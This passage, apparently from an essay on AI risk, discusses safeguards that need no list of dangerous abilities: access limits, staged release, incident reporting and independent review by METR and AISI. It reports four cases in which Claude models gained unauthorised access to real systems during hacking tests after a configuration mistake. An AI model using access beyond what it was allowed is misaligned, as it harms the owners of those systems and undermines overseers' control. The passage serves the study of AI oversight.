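METR's November assessment provided part of such a view. It found that AI was mostly helping people, with early signs of more independent work in parts of model training. By October 2026, Claude led 26% of AI development tasks, according to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces. That is well short of what Cotra described, but closer to it than one would guess from the products on sale.

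If forecasts are unbiased, Narayanan has a stronger case against restricting people's freedom because of speculative risks, since nobody can claim that the true risks are systematically higher than the estimates. But unbiased forecasts don't imply the gradual warning he expects. Errors that balance out on average can still be large, as many have been in AI forecasting, and a large jump in capabilities could come without the small incidents that defenders were supposed to learn from.

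### Safeguards that need no list of abilities

Some safeguards work even if nobody foresaw the dangerous ability. The simplest is to limit who can use a model and what it can affect. A model with no connection to a company's bank account can't spend the company's money, whether by an expected method or a new one. These limits also make a model less useful. An agent without internet access, for example, can't look anything up online.

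Such limits also have to actually be in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Limits on who may download a model have a further drawback, because researchers use openly available models to study safety and capabilities without needing a company's permission.

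Staged release means giving a model to a small group first and to more people later. If 10,000 uses pass without a serious incident, the true incident rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, by the same reasoning that RAND applied to driverless cars. A million uses could still produce up to 300 incidents, so each stage should be only moderately larger than the last. The company loses sales while it waits. Staged release also doesn't address the risks from models that the company uses internally, and a new model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it.

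Incident reporting lets people learn about abilities that no test revealed. The EU code gives companies 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, to make a first report after becoming aware of an incident, so the deadline doesn't help with incidents nobody has noticed. Anthropic found three of its four incidents in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. It found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened, while preparing files for METR.

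The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found no further cases as serious as the four. A company that reports such cases therefore has to do the search as well as face the embarrassment, and a company that looks carefully may appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look.

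Independent review can catch errors in all of these safeguards, but it needs skilled people, time and access to confidential information. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release but could not verify the final version of the model's safeguards, and that OpenAI had no obligation to follow AISI's advice. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

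METR's reviews support only part of this criticism. METR contradicted Anthropic in public and controlled its own conclusions, and the terms of its reviews improved between October and November. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the October review. For the November assessment, it could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing evidence mattered. METR still had to ask readers to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".
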